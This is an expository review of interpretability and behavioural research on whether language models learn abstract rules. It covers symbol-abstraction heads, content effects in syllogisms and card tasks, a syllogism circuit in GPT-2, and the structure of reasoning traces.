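When Li and Webb kept training the networks with small vocabularies well after their accuracy had levelled off, the networks' low flip rates rose sharply. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones. Here, though, the networks could already handle new prompts, and the change did not show in their ordinary accuracy.

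With a vocabulary of 50 words, the flip rate rose after about 6.5 times as many training steps as the network took to reach 95% accuracy. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve and about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, took longer to reach 95% accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

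A small vocabulary therefore delayed the abstract rule but didn't prevent it. This complicates any comparison between models, because two networks with the same design, data and accuracy could still use different procedures if one had trained for longer. Li and Webb didn't identify the early procedure in detail. They describe it as relying on statistics of individual words, but in the vocabulary experiment every word was equally likely to have either role, so a word by itself gave no information about the rule. The network may instead have learned a separate check for each word, which would be feasible with 50 words and much harder with 5,000.

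### A different way of applying the rule

The trained networks reproduced only part of Llama's procedure. Li and Webb found three attention heads in the first layer with the main signs of symbol abstraction heads. At the third word, these heads attended to the earlier matching word and produced similar output for all prompts with the same rule. Copying that output between prompts changed the answer. Abstraction heads don't seem to need a large network. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and use it to produce the right output.

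Li and Webb's networks seemed to use a rotation instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads. At the end of the prompt, the network holds "sun" and "tree" in two different sets of directions, one for role A and one for role B. The later layers read the answer from a fixed place. Under one rule, the middle layers rotate the activity so that the other word ends up there, and under the other they leave it unrotated. The outcome is the same as in Llama, but the network doesn't predict a role and then look up its word.

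The researchers tested this account with probes. They kept the final two words the same throughout and trained a probe on ABA prompts to detect when the first of these words was the correct answer. Under ABA, the correct answer is always the word with role A, so the probe could have learned to detect either the role or the answer. Under ABB, the correct answer is the word with role B, so the probe's output on ABB prompts shows which one it detected. In the first five layers, the output always matched the role, and from the eighth layer on it always matched the answer, with a gradual change in between.

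This is consistent with a rotation, but the evidence is weaker than for the abstraction heads because Li and Webb report no experiment that blocked or reversed the rotation. If they are right, the small networks and Llama share the step that works out the rule but apply the rule differently.

Li and Webb suggest, but haven't tested, that a network may need a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, before it develops the two later kinds of head. If so, training data would affect how a network applies a rule as well as whether it learns one.

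### Data or architecture

Li and Webb removed, one at a time, several transformer features that might help with abstract rules, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A transformer's MLPs normally use the same weights at every position in the text, so they treat a word the same way wherever it appears. Networks with separate weights for each position still had a flip rate of 100%. An attention head normally transforms each token in three ways, which determine what the token looks for, what it matches and what information it passes on. Using the same transformation for all three made no difference either. Replacing the head's usual way of comparing tokens with a small learned network lowered the average flip rate to about 90% and made it vary more between runs.

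They then removed attention and trained a plain multilayer perceptron that received all the words at once. It had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Tying words to roles lowered its flip rate much as it had in the transformer. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the architecture for whether a network represents roles abstractly.

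Other work supports part of this conclusion. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that multilayer perceptrons did better than transformers on several relational reasoning tasks from psychology, although they say it is unclear how the two compare at larger scales. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated networks' internal representations with an equation that pairs each word with a role, such as "cats" with subject and "dogs" with object. When they replaced a network's own representation with the equation's output, the network's behaviour hardly changed. This worked for perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers trained on small tasks, and they found similar structure in seven large language models, including GPT-2 XL. Since GPT-2 XL did poorly on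 the ABA and ABB patterns, representing words and roles this way is evidently not enough to solve that task.

There is also a mathematical result that seems to contradict the finding about perceptrons. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that standard multilayer perceptrons can't apply a learned pattern to symbols that never appeared in training, however much data they have. Transformers can, because attention can detect that two copies of an unfamiliar symbol match. For a simplified one-layer transformer that assigns a number to each pattern, they showed that, with high probability,

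$$\text{error}\le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is a small allowance for bad luck, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity $\rho$ is high when no symbol appears much more often than the others. If the most common symbol appears in one example in 50, then $\rho=50$ and $\sqrt{1/\rho}$ is 0.14. If it appears in one in 5,000, this falls to 0.014. More examples can't make up for a lack of diversity, because they reduce only the first term.

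The two findings are compatible because Li and Webb's test prompts were new combinations of words from the training vocabulary, so their perceptrons never had to handle an unknown word. The theorem implies that architecture would matter if they did. Even transformers have trouble when the answer itself is an unfamiliar symbol, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that large ones fail to learn to copy such symbols. Architecture can also affect how much data a network needs. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head made matching symbols easier to detect and cut the data needed by a factor of about ten.

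The flip rate is also too coarse to show that perceptrons and transformers reason alike. A perceptron has no separate activity for the third word, so Li and Webb had to apply the intervention to its whole internal state. A flip then shows that the network uses some word-independent signal for the rule, but not where the signal comes from or how the network uses it. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the perceptron implements the rule. In the experiments on modular addition, the amount of attention in a network largely determined whether it learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. The perceptron and the transformer could differ as much as those two algorithms do and still have the same flip rate.

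### From small networks to large models

Li and Webb trained their networks on data for only one task. A large language model learns from a mixture of text in which any one pattern is a tiny part, and developers then train it further by other methods. It may have to share its capacity among many patterns, and the experiment with the two-layer network suggests that capacity affects which solution a network learns first. Li and Webb say it is unclear how these conditions would affect the late appearance of abstract rules.

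GPT-2 Small had no clear abstraction heads when Yang and colleagues tested it, but networks of the same design developed them when Li and Webb trained them on suitable data. The model's design and size therefore don't prevent these heads from forming. Its training data, or the need to learn everything else in that data, is a more likely cause of their absence.

It's much harder to predict which rules a large model will have learned abstractly. Ordinary text has far more than 500 different words, but they aren't interchangeable, and many of them usually appear in the same few roles. The small experiments don't provide a way to measure where a real collection of text falls between the two extremes. If their results apply to large models at all, two models trained on different data would be most likely to share an abstract procedure for patterns that appeared with many different words in both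 sets of training data. If a pattern appeared only in a narrow set of phrases in one model's data, that model might rely on the phrases instead, and its answers could look the same as the other model's until someone changed the words. Testing this would require large models that differ only in their training data.

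## Whether the form of an inference survives a change of content

The words in the ABA and ABB tests are arbitrary, so nothing a model knows about dogs or trees favours one answer over another. But in an ordinary argument, what a model has learned about guns or diamonds from its training text can favour a verdict that the logic doesn't support. Psychologists call it a content effect when the believability of a conclusion changes whether someone judges the argument valid.

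### Syllogisms and cards

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. These two have the same form:

- All roses are plants, and some plants are red, so some roses are red.
- All roses are plants, and some plants are trees, so some roses are trees.

Neither argument is valid, because the red plants and the trees might not include any roses. People accept arguments like the first much more readily. In a classic experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusions were believable.

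Lampinen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether language models do the same. They gave new syllogisms to people and to five models (Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2). Both people and models did better when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. They erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people and most of the models relied more on the logic, but Chinchilla and the smallest PaLM 2 relied mostly on content in both cases.

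Invented words remove the influence of belief. On arguments that used them, the PaLM 2 models could still distinguish valid from invalid fairly well, while Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 tended to call every argument valid. So models with a similar bias on familiar subjects behaved quite differently when they could rely only on an argument's form.

In the Wason task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A must have a 4 on its other side. The correct choices are A and 7, because only those cards could break the rule. Most people choose A and 4 because of matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults and the cards show people's drinks and ages.

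Models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the five. They were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes. They chose the matching pair less often, but more often turned over a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the K. Scoring the models' answers another way made some of their errors more like people's, so the difference depends partly on method. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) did find errors resembling matching bias, and the models it tested reasoned better about rules of obligation and permission than about descriptive rules.

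### Scores of later models

Some later models hardly show the effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on syllogisms where belief and logic agreed and on syllogisms where they conflicted. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap in points |
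|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

Twelve of the 14 models did better when belief and logic agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points. Neither size nor training as a reasoning model explains the differences between models, since GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next Thinking are both reasoning models, and GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the two, had almost no gap. A model that is right nearly every time cannot have a large gap, so Gemini's result shows only that content rarely changed its answers on arguments of this difficulty.

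Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. The study measured the content effect as

$$\text{CE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{VB}-a_{VU})+(a_{IU}-a_{IB})\big]$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $V$ and $I$ stand for valid and invalid arguments, and $B$ and $U$ for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Answering at once, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 100% of valid believable arguments but only 60.9% of valid unbelievable ones. On invalid arguments, it was right 98.0% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable and 67.5% when it was believable. The two differences average 34.8 points, so its content effect was 0.348. A score of 1 would mean that belief alone decided the verdict.

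Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when they answered at once and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned in writing. Only Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect to begin with, didn't improve.

Each of these figures comes from four groups of roughly 100 arguments, so differences of about 0.01 mean little. Small samples were also a problem in the competition SemEval-2026 Task 11. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divided each system's accuracy by $1+\ln(1+\text{CE})$, where CE is the content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes another entry, warns that this formula can penalise accurate systems too heavily and may not separate a real content effect from noise.

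### Interference or no separate procedure

A content effect has two main explanations. On the interference account, the model has a formal procedure that works for any subject, but its knowledge of the world sometimes overrides or distorts the result. On the pattern-matching account, the model compares the whole problem with patterns it has learned instead of using a formal procedure, and both the logical words and the subject matter contribute to the match.

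Accuracy scores can't show whether a model has a formal procedure that its knowledge interferes with or only matches patterns, because both explanations predict that models will do worse on unbelievable arguments. Removing the parts of the model that supply the knowledge could distinguish them. If there is a formal procedure, the removal should improve the model's verdicts on unbelievable arguments, and the remaining parts should be enough to judge arguments on every subject. If there is only pattern matching, the removal should make the model worse at reasoning generally, and no single set of parts should be enough for every subject.

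Lampinen and colleagues suggested something closer to interference, in which a model learns when to favour the logical answer over the intuitive one. After seeing a few solved examples, Chinchilla went from strongly biased answers to nearly perfect ones on simple questions that began with premises such as "if puddles are bigger than seas". The model could evidently make inferences it had been getting wrong, though the examples might instead have taught it a narrow rule for questions of that type.

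### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a formal procedure inside GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The model read "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters for the three terms, and had to give C a higher score than B. B is the middle term, which links the other two and should drop out of the conclusion. Kim and colleagues proposed that this happens in four steps:

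1. Some attention heads notice that "all A are" has appeared before and predict the word that followed it. This favours B, the wrong answer.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect that the term is a repeat and collect information about it.
3. At C, where the model has first seen both premises in full, the tenth head in layer 11 reads from the second B and lowers B's score.
4. Mover heads carry this information, together with C itself, to the end of the text, and the prediction changes from B to C.

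To find the suppression step, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restored individual activity values from the intact argument. They also tested the whole circuit by replacing heads' activity with its average. Performance fell without the circuit and recovered fully with only the circuit. The same happened with numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all". To that extent, the circuit works independently of content, as do the abstract-role heads in the ABA and ABB tests.

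With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was also nearly sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "all people are blond". Kim and colleagues concluded that other heads, which encode common-sense knowledge, contaminate the formal mechanism. They found further evidence by changing only the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect whether C beats B. On average, the right answer's lead didn't change when the arguments used letters but shrank by 0.66 when they used words, though this drop varied widely between arguments.

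The result for false premises fits poorly with the interference account. If the heads outside the circuit only supplied misleading beliefs, removing them should have helped the model most on these arguments. Instead, the circuit alone did worse than the full model, so some of those heads must have been supporting the right answer. The experiment with the subject shows that content matters, but both accounts predict that result, so it doesn't distinguish interference from pattern matching.

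The circuit may also do something simpler than logic. By the end of the prompt, A and B have each appeared twice and C only once, so a model could succeed by suppressing repeated terms, much as models do in the task about John and Mary. A model using that rule would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, although nothing follows from those premises. Kim and colleagues tested 15 argument schemes, all valid, so their results can't show whether the circuit responds to validity.

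GPT-2 Medium's results on the 15 schemes make it hard to describe its ability as a general procedure for syllogisms. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient in all four schemes where accuracy was at least 60%, and none of those four contains a negation. In eight of the 15, the model chose the middle term more often than the right answer, and in one it was right only 4% of the time.

Comparing differently trained models gave a more favourable result. Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, which come from two different developers, had a similar flow of information and suppressed the middle term at a similar point. Qwen2.5 models also suppressed it, but at the last word of the prompt. The smallest Pythia models had no stable pattern. Suppression therefore seems to be a fairly common solution, but sharing it is weak evidence of reasoning ability. Pythia-1B had the shared pattern but got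 only 30% of the arguments with letters right, while the Qwen models, which had a variant of the pattern, got all of them right.

Kim and colleagues also examined a copy of GPT-2 Medium that had been trained further on argumentative texts. Its activity was almost indistinguishable from the original's, so the mechanism probably comes from ordinary text prediction.

### Validity and plausibility

A model might also confuse validity with truth because it represents them similarly. Bertolazzi and colleagues had models judge whether arguments were valid and, separately, whether their conclusions were true in the real world. They averaged each model's activity just before its answer and took two differences:

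$$v_{\text{validity}}=\mu_{\text{valid}}-\mu_{\text{invalid}}\qquad v_{\text{plausibility}}=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average over the cases that received that answer from the model, rightly or wrongly. In late layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector could reverse nearly all of a model's verdicts on validity, and the plausibility vector did the same for judgements of truth. In early layers, neither had much effect.

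The two vectors point in similar directions. In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors' cosine similarity averaged between 0.48 and 0.64. A similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. As controls, the researchers compared the validity vector with vectors that distinguish harmless from harmful requests and broader from narrower terms. Those similarities were all between −0.17 and 0.13.

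Adding the plausibility vector while a model was judging validity could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, adding such a vector in at least one layer reversed more than 75% of the answers. Models whose two vectors were more similar tended to have larger content effects, with the effect rising by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

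This shows that the two judgements share something that affects the answer, but the shared part may come late in the process. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the vectors take effect in layers where the model is preparing to output one of them. Having the model answer with arbitrary labels would help show how much of the similarity comes from the output words. Written reasoning, however, greatly reduced the content effect but left the similarity of the vectors unchanged, so a model can represent validity and plausibility similarly and still distinguish them in its verdicts.

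Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by steering. They subtracted the average activity in the truth task from the average activity in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the result to the model's activity while it judged arguments. At the best layer, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and Qwen3-14B's from 0.213 to 0.043.

The change in accuracy matters more for choosing between the two accounts. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors as before, though they depended less on belief. If interference had been masking a sound formal procedure, accuracy should have risen further, as it did with written reasoning (94.6%). For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, which would be the best evidence here for interference. However, the 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because it matches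 to two decimal places a figure the paper gives for the same model with written reasoning.

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe how Valentino and colleagues (2026) built their steering vectors by contrasting activity that led to correct answers with activity that led to content-biased ones. Such a vector may reduce errors, but it can't show why they occur, because it is built to point towards correct answers.

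Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so a model rarely has to distinguish validity from truth. Li and Webb's small networks had a similar problem when each word always had the same role, because a shortcut then worked as well as the rule. No one has yet tested whether adding valid arguments with false premises to a large model's training data would separate the two directions.

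### Comparisons with human errors

The strongest case for pattern matching comes from everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models. In one of their 433 problems, soup is on a table when someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer".

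People were right 71% of the time, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61%. The kinds of problem that were hard for people were also hard for this model, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. For example, both did better on compass directions when the landmark was a city than when it was a painting. Other models from several developers made similar errors.

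Changing a single irrelevant word could have a very large effect. With "coffee" in place of "soup", 79% of people gave the intended answer, but with "stew", fewer than 1% did. Inattention doesn't explain such errors, because people who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later. Ambiguity might explain some of them, since a reader may reasonably assume that someone who turns on the stove is about to heat the stew. Filling in what a story leaves out isn't a mistake in everyday reasoning, as it would be in a syllogism.

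Studdiford and Lupyan then used patching to classify attention heads. For the problem about the painting, they changed either the relation (north to south), which alters the right answer, or the object (painting to mountain), which doesn't. They classed heads that responded more to the change of relation as abstraction-sensitive and those that responded more to the change of object as content-sensitive. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between the model's answers and people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did.

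This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the match depends on which problems are harder than others. A head that responds to objects is almost certain to contribute to that pattern, while a head that helped equally with every object would contribute little, however important it was to the reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan also report that the models' accuracy fell more without the content-sensitive heads, as the pattern-matching account predicts. But these heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later layers. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would be a fairer test.

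Studdiford and Lupyan found heads that responded to the relations, and they don't claim that models lack abstract representations. They argue that these heads contribute less to human-like answers. More accurate models were also less like people. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, because they avoided errors that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that such models may have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, without reasoning more abstractly in general, but they couldn't examine these models internally.

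Similarity to people also depends on which part of the reasoning researchers measure. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a psychological theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into particular fallacies, and found that the errors of 38 models overlapped with the predicted ones. The paper does not claim that the underlying mechanisms are the same in models and people.

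In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well players gathered evidence and how well they drew conclusions from it. Players pressed four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then named the odd one out. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from the results at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press next. The best models and the average person both succeeded about 61% of the time, so the difference didn't show in the overall success rate.

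### A shared bias without a shared form

Content effects are one of the more dependable regularities across differently trained models, appearing in models from many developers. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may copy the errors in human-written text, or they may develop the same bias as people independently, because most training text is believable and relying on believability helps them predict it. Either way, models trained on different text could acquire the same bias through different procedures, such as extra attention heads in one model and similar directions for validity and truth in another.

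The regularity also depends on content by definition. Suppose two models are equally biased, but one has learned from its training text that a certain herb cures fevers and the other has learned that it doesn't. If both were given the same invalid argument that the herb cures fevers, the first would tend to accept it and the second to reject it. A researcher would have to know what each model had learned about the herb to predict its response, whereas a shared formal procedure would lead both to reject the argument regardless of what they had learned.

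## Whether written reasoning follows a common order of steps

Most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested were less influenced by believable conclusions when they reasoned in writing. Researchers can read the sequence of steps in a reasoning trace without access to the model's internal activity. If differently trained models reason in the same way, their traces may show the same kinds of steps in the same order, whatever the problem.

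Reasoning traces for hard problems can run to thousands of words, so researchers first reduce them to something they can count. Some label each sentence with its purpose. Others record which earlier statements each statement depends on.

### Labelling sentences as episodes

The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 theory of mathematical problem solving, which he based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes, such as reading the problem, planning and verifying. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied his categories to 3,087 sentences that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 38 problems from the SAT, a US college admission test. The categories weren't obvious from the text alone. GPT-4.1 matched 59.5% of the human labels without guidance and 68.1% with a detailed guidebook and examples.

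In December 2025, Li, Fan and colleagues published a much larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models' attempts at the same 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They used eight labels, illustrated here with an invented trace about adding 27, 48 and 35.

| Episode | Purpose of the sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
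| Read | Restates the problem | "The question asks for the sum of 27, 48 and 35." |
| Analyze | Recalls a principle or draws a firm inference | "The order of the numbers doesn't affect the total." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, I will add the first two numbers." |
| Implement | Carries out the step | "27 + 48 = 75, and 75 + 35 = 110." |
| Explore | Suggests a possibility without committing to it | "Maybe rounding would be quicker." |
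| Verify | Checks a result or method | "Let me check: 30 + 50 + 35 is 115, minus 5 is 110." |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation | "Hmm, wait." |
| Answer | Gives the answer to the problem | "The answer is 110." |

GPT-5 did the labelling, with the guidebook, the problem and the preceding text and labels in front of it. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 86.3% of the time. Two labellers will agree on some sentences by luck, so the researchers also calculated kappa, which corrects for this:

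$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5's kappa was 0.83, which implies that chance would have produced about 20% agreement.

GPT-5's labels agree well with people's overall, but the errors are concentrated between Analyze and Implement. GPT-5 chose Implement for 16% of the sentences that people had labelled Analyze, so the distinction between thinking about a problem and working on it is rather uncertain. The scheme also gives each sentence only one label. If a model writes "Maybe we can try x = 2" and then does the calculation, the first sentence counts as Explore and the calculation as Implement, although the whole passage is exploratory.

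### Three phases and a loop

To compare traces of different lengths, Li and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and calculated where each kind of episode fell:

$$\tilde f_{c,b}=\frac{f_{c,b}}{\sum_{b'}f_{c,b'}}$$

where $f_{c,b}$ is the number of tokens of episode type $c$ in part $b$. In the averages for reasoning models, three phases appeared. Read, Analyze and Plan were concentrated near the start, Implement peaked in the middle, and Verify rose steadily towards the end, where the model gave its answer. Explore mostly came early, and Monitor was most frequent at the two ends.

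Part of this order comes from the definitions. The guidebook describes Read as usually the initial phase and Plan as preceding the action it announces, and GPT-5 could see what came before each sentence. The human labellers used the same guidebook, so their agreement with GPT-5 can't show that the phases exist independently of the guidebook. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since a model must have a result before it can check it. Showing the labeller one sentence at a time, in random order, would help show how much of the pattern remains without the surrounding context.

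The averages can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model does all its checking in the last quarter of a trace, and another checks evenly throughout. The first model's shares of checking in the four quarters are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the second's are 0.25 each. The average is 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.625, which rises sharply at the end even though the second model has no final checking phase. The formula also gives a trace with one sentence of checking as much weight in the Verify curve as a trace with a hundred.

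Li and colleagues looked for shorter sequences too, such as Explore followed by Monitor. They scored each sequence by how well its presence in a trace predicted which group of models the trace came from:

$$I(X;G)=\sum_{x,g}p(x,g)\log\frac{p(x,g)}{p(x)\,p(g)}$$

where $x$ records whether the sequence is present and $g$ is the group. The score is zero if the sequence is equally common in both groups. The sequences that best separated reasoning models from ordinary ones were loops between Explore and Monitor, and returns from Verify to Explore also ranked highly. Ordinary models mostly moved straight towards carrying out a calculation.

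Length accounts for some of this contrast. The reasoning models' traces averaged roughly 8,800 to 12,900 tokens and the ordinary models' responses 690 to 2,650, so a reasoning trace is more likely to contain any given sequence at least once. The share of text spent on each kind of step is more convincing evidence, because it doesn't automatically grow with length. Explore took up 9 to 14% of the reasoning models' traces but less than 3% of the ordinary models' responses, and Verify took up 9 to 12% of the traces but 3 to 5% of the responses.

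These loops are hard to fit into a fixed sequence of stages. A model that checks a result, finds a problem and starts exploring again goes through the stages several times, possibly in a different order each time. The three phases therefore describe a tendency across a whole trace.

In 500 traces from five open models, correct answers were associated with moving from Explore to Monitor or Analyze, and wrong answers with moving from Explore directly to Verify or Answer. So the order of steps varies even among traces that fit the same general description. The association doesn't show that changing the order would help, because a difficult problem could produce both aimless exploration and a wrong answer.

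The 15 models were less varied in their training than they might appear. Only seven were reasoning models with visible traces. Six of these were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen models, or Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning.

### Two models on hard and easy problems

Li and colleagues also gave four of the models 50 grade-school word problems. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode show how much a resemblance between models can depend on the problems. The figures are percentages of each model's tokens.

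| Episode | DeepSeek-R1, hard | Qwen-3-32B, hard | DeepSeek-R1, easy | Qwen-3-32B, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 3.47 | 2.88 | 21.82 | 6.53 |
| Analyze | 30.75 | 25.58 | 13.04 | 5.70 |
| Plan | 5.67 | 7.79 | 4.13 | 5.40 |
| Implement | 36.35 | 36.86 | 29.69 | 16.48 |
| Explore | 9.21 | 11.56 | 6.88 | 3.52 |
| Verify | 10.16 | 10.54 | 8.19 | 55.89 |
| Answer | 2.86 | 3.04 | 14.88 | 4.18 |
| Monitor | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 2.30 |

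A simple measure of the difference between two profiles is

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c|$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the two models' percentages for episode $c$. The sum is halved because any extra text in one category means less in another, so $d$ is the percentage of one model's text that would need a different label for the profiles to match. On the hard problems, the differences add up to 11.52, which gives $d=5.8$ percentage points. On the easy problems, they add up to 99.79, which gives $d=49.9$.

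Qwen-3-32B and DeepSeek-R1 divided their reasoning in much the same way on hard problems but not on easy ones, where checking took up more than half of Qwen-3-32B's text and less than a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's. The models may look alike on hard problems because solving one takes a good deal of analysis, calculation and checking, whereas a model can solve an easy one whether it checks once, many times or not at all.

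The percentages can't rule out a common order, since both models might read, calculate and then check, with Qwen-3-32B checking for longer. The easy set was small, and humans checked GPT-5's labels only for hard problems, but these two limits seem unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 48 points in a single category.

On the hard problems, the same calculation puts DeepSeek-R1 closer to Phi-4-Reasoning, a model from another developer (5.0 points), than to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 itself (7.2 points). Li and colleagues take the distilled models' profiles as a sign that distillation passes on the structure of a teacher's reasoning. That may be true, but we can't tell from a similar profile where a model learned to reason.

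Later training can matter more than the original developer. L1, a method that trains a model to keep within a requested length, changed the profile of that same 1.5-billion-parameter model by 13.6 points and reduced its share of Verify from 11.4% to 7.0%. Turning off Qwen-3-32B's reasoning mode changed its profile by 32.9 points. Another method for shortening traces changed the small model's profile by only 6.2 points, so shortening traces doesn't always change the profile much.

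The branch of mathematics seems to matter less than the difficulty of the problem. In seven areas, from algebra to geometry, Implement averaged 28 to 36% of the text and Verify 11 to 20%. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that averaging over unrelated problems did not produce the three phases. But these percentages don't measure the order of the steps. They also don't match the figures for individual models, since Monitor averaged at least 4.9% in every area but no model's overall figure was above 3.0%. The two sets of averages may weight the traces differently.

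### Maps of which claims depend on which

Episode labels don't distinguish adding 27, 48 and 35 digit by digit from adding them with a running total, because both methods produce Implement sentences followed by an Answer. A map of the individual claims would show the difference.

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues made such maps from models' traces on grid-based logic puzzles. Each node is one claim, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9", and an arrow runs to it from each claim the model used to derive it. One language model extracts the claims and another identifies the arrows. A program then tests every checkable claim against the puzzle's rules and solution. This check makes the evidence about individual steps more objective than episode labels, which depend on a reader's judgement of what a sentence is for.

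The researchers wanted to measure how directly a trace leads to the solution. They start with equal weight on every claim that rests on no earlier claim, and pass the weight along the arrows, splitting it equally where one claim supports several. If $p(v)$ is claim $v$'s share of all the weight that passes through the map, then

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)\qquad \eta=\frac{\log|V|-H}{\log|V|-\log|C^*|}$$

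where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number that specifies the solution. $H$ is high when the weight is widely spread. For example, take a trace with 100 claims for a puzzle whose solution needs 10. If all 100 claims have equal shares, the efficiency $\eta$ is 0. If the weight falls equally on only 10 claims, it is 1, and if it falls equally on 32, it is about 0.5.

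In one example, Qwen3 235B twice solved the same puzzle, which requires placing tents on a grid. One trace was focused and the other digressed into many side claims, although only the random choice of words differed between the runs. A difference between single traces from two models is therefore weak evidence that the models reason differently. To show that they do, researchers need many traces from each model, and the traces must differ more between models than within each one.

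Average efficiency also varied between models, even at puzzle sizes where every puzzle was solved, and Berdoz and colleagues found that models divided their text differently between solving, checking and wandering. The length of a trace had almost no correlation with its efficiency (−0.05), but it did correlate with the amount of checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution (0.53). This fits Qwen-3-32B's behaviour on grade-school problems, where much of the text came after the main work.

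The maps contain errors. The researchers inspected 200 of the derivations and found 75.5% fully correct, though they counted even one missing premise as a failure. Average efficiency changed by only 1.9% when they used other language models to extract the claims, so the overall score seems more reliable than any single arrow in a map.

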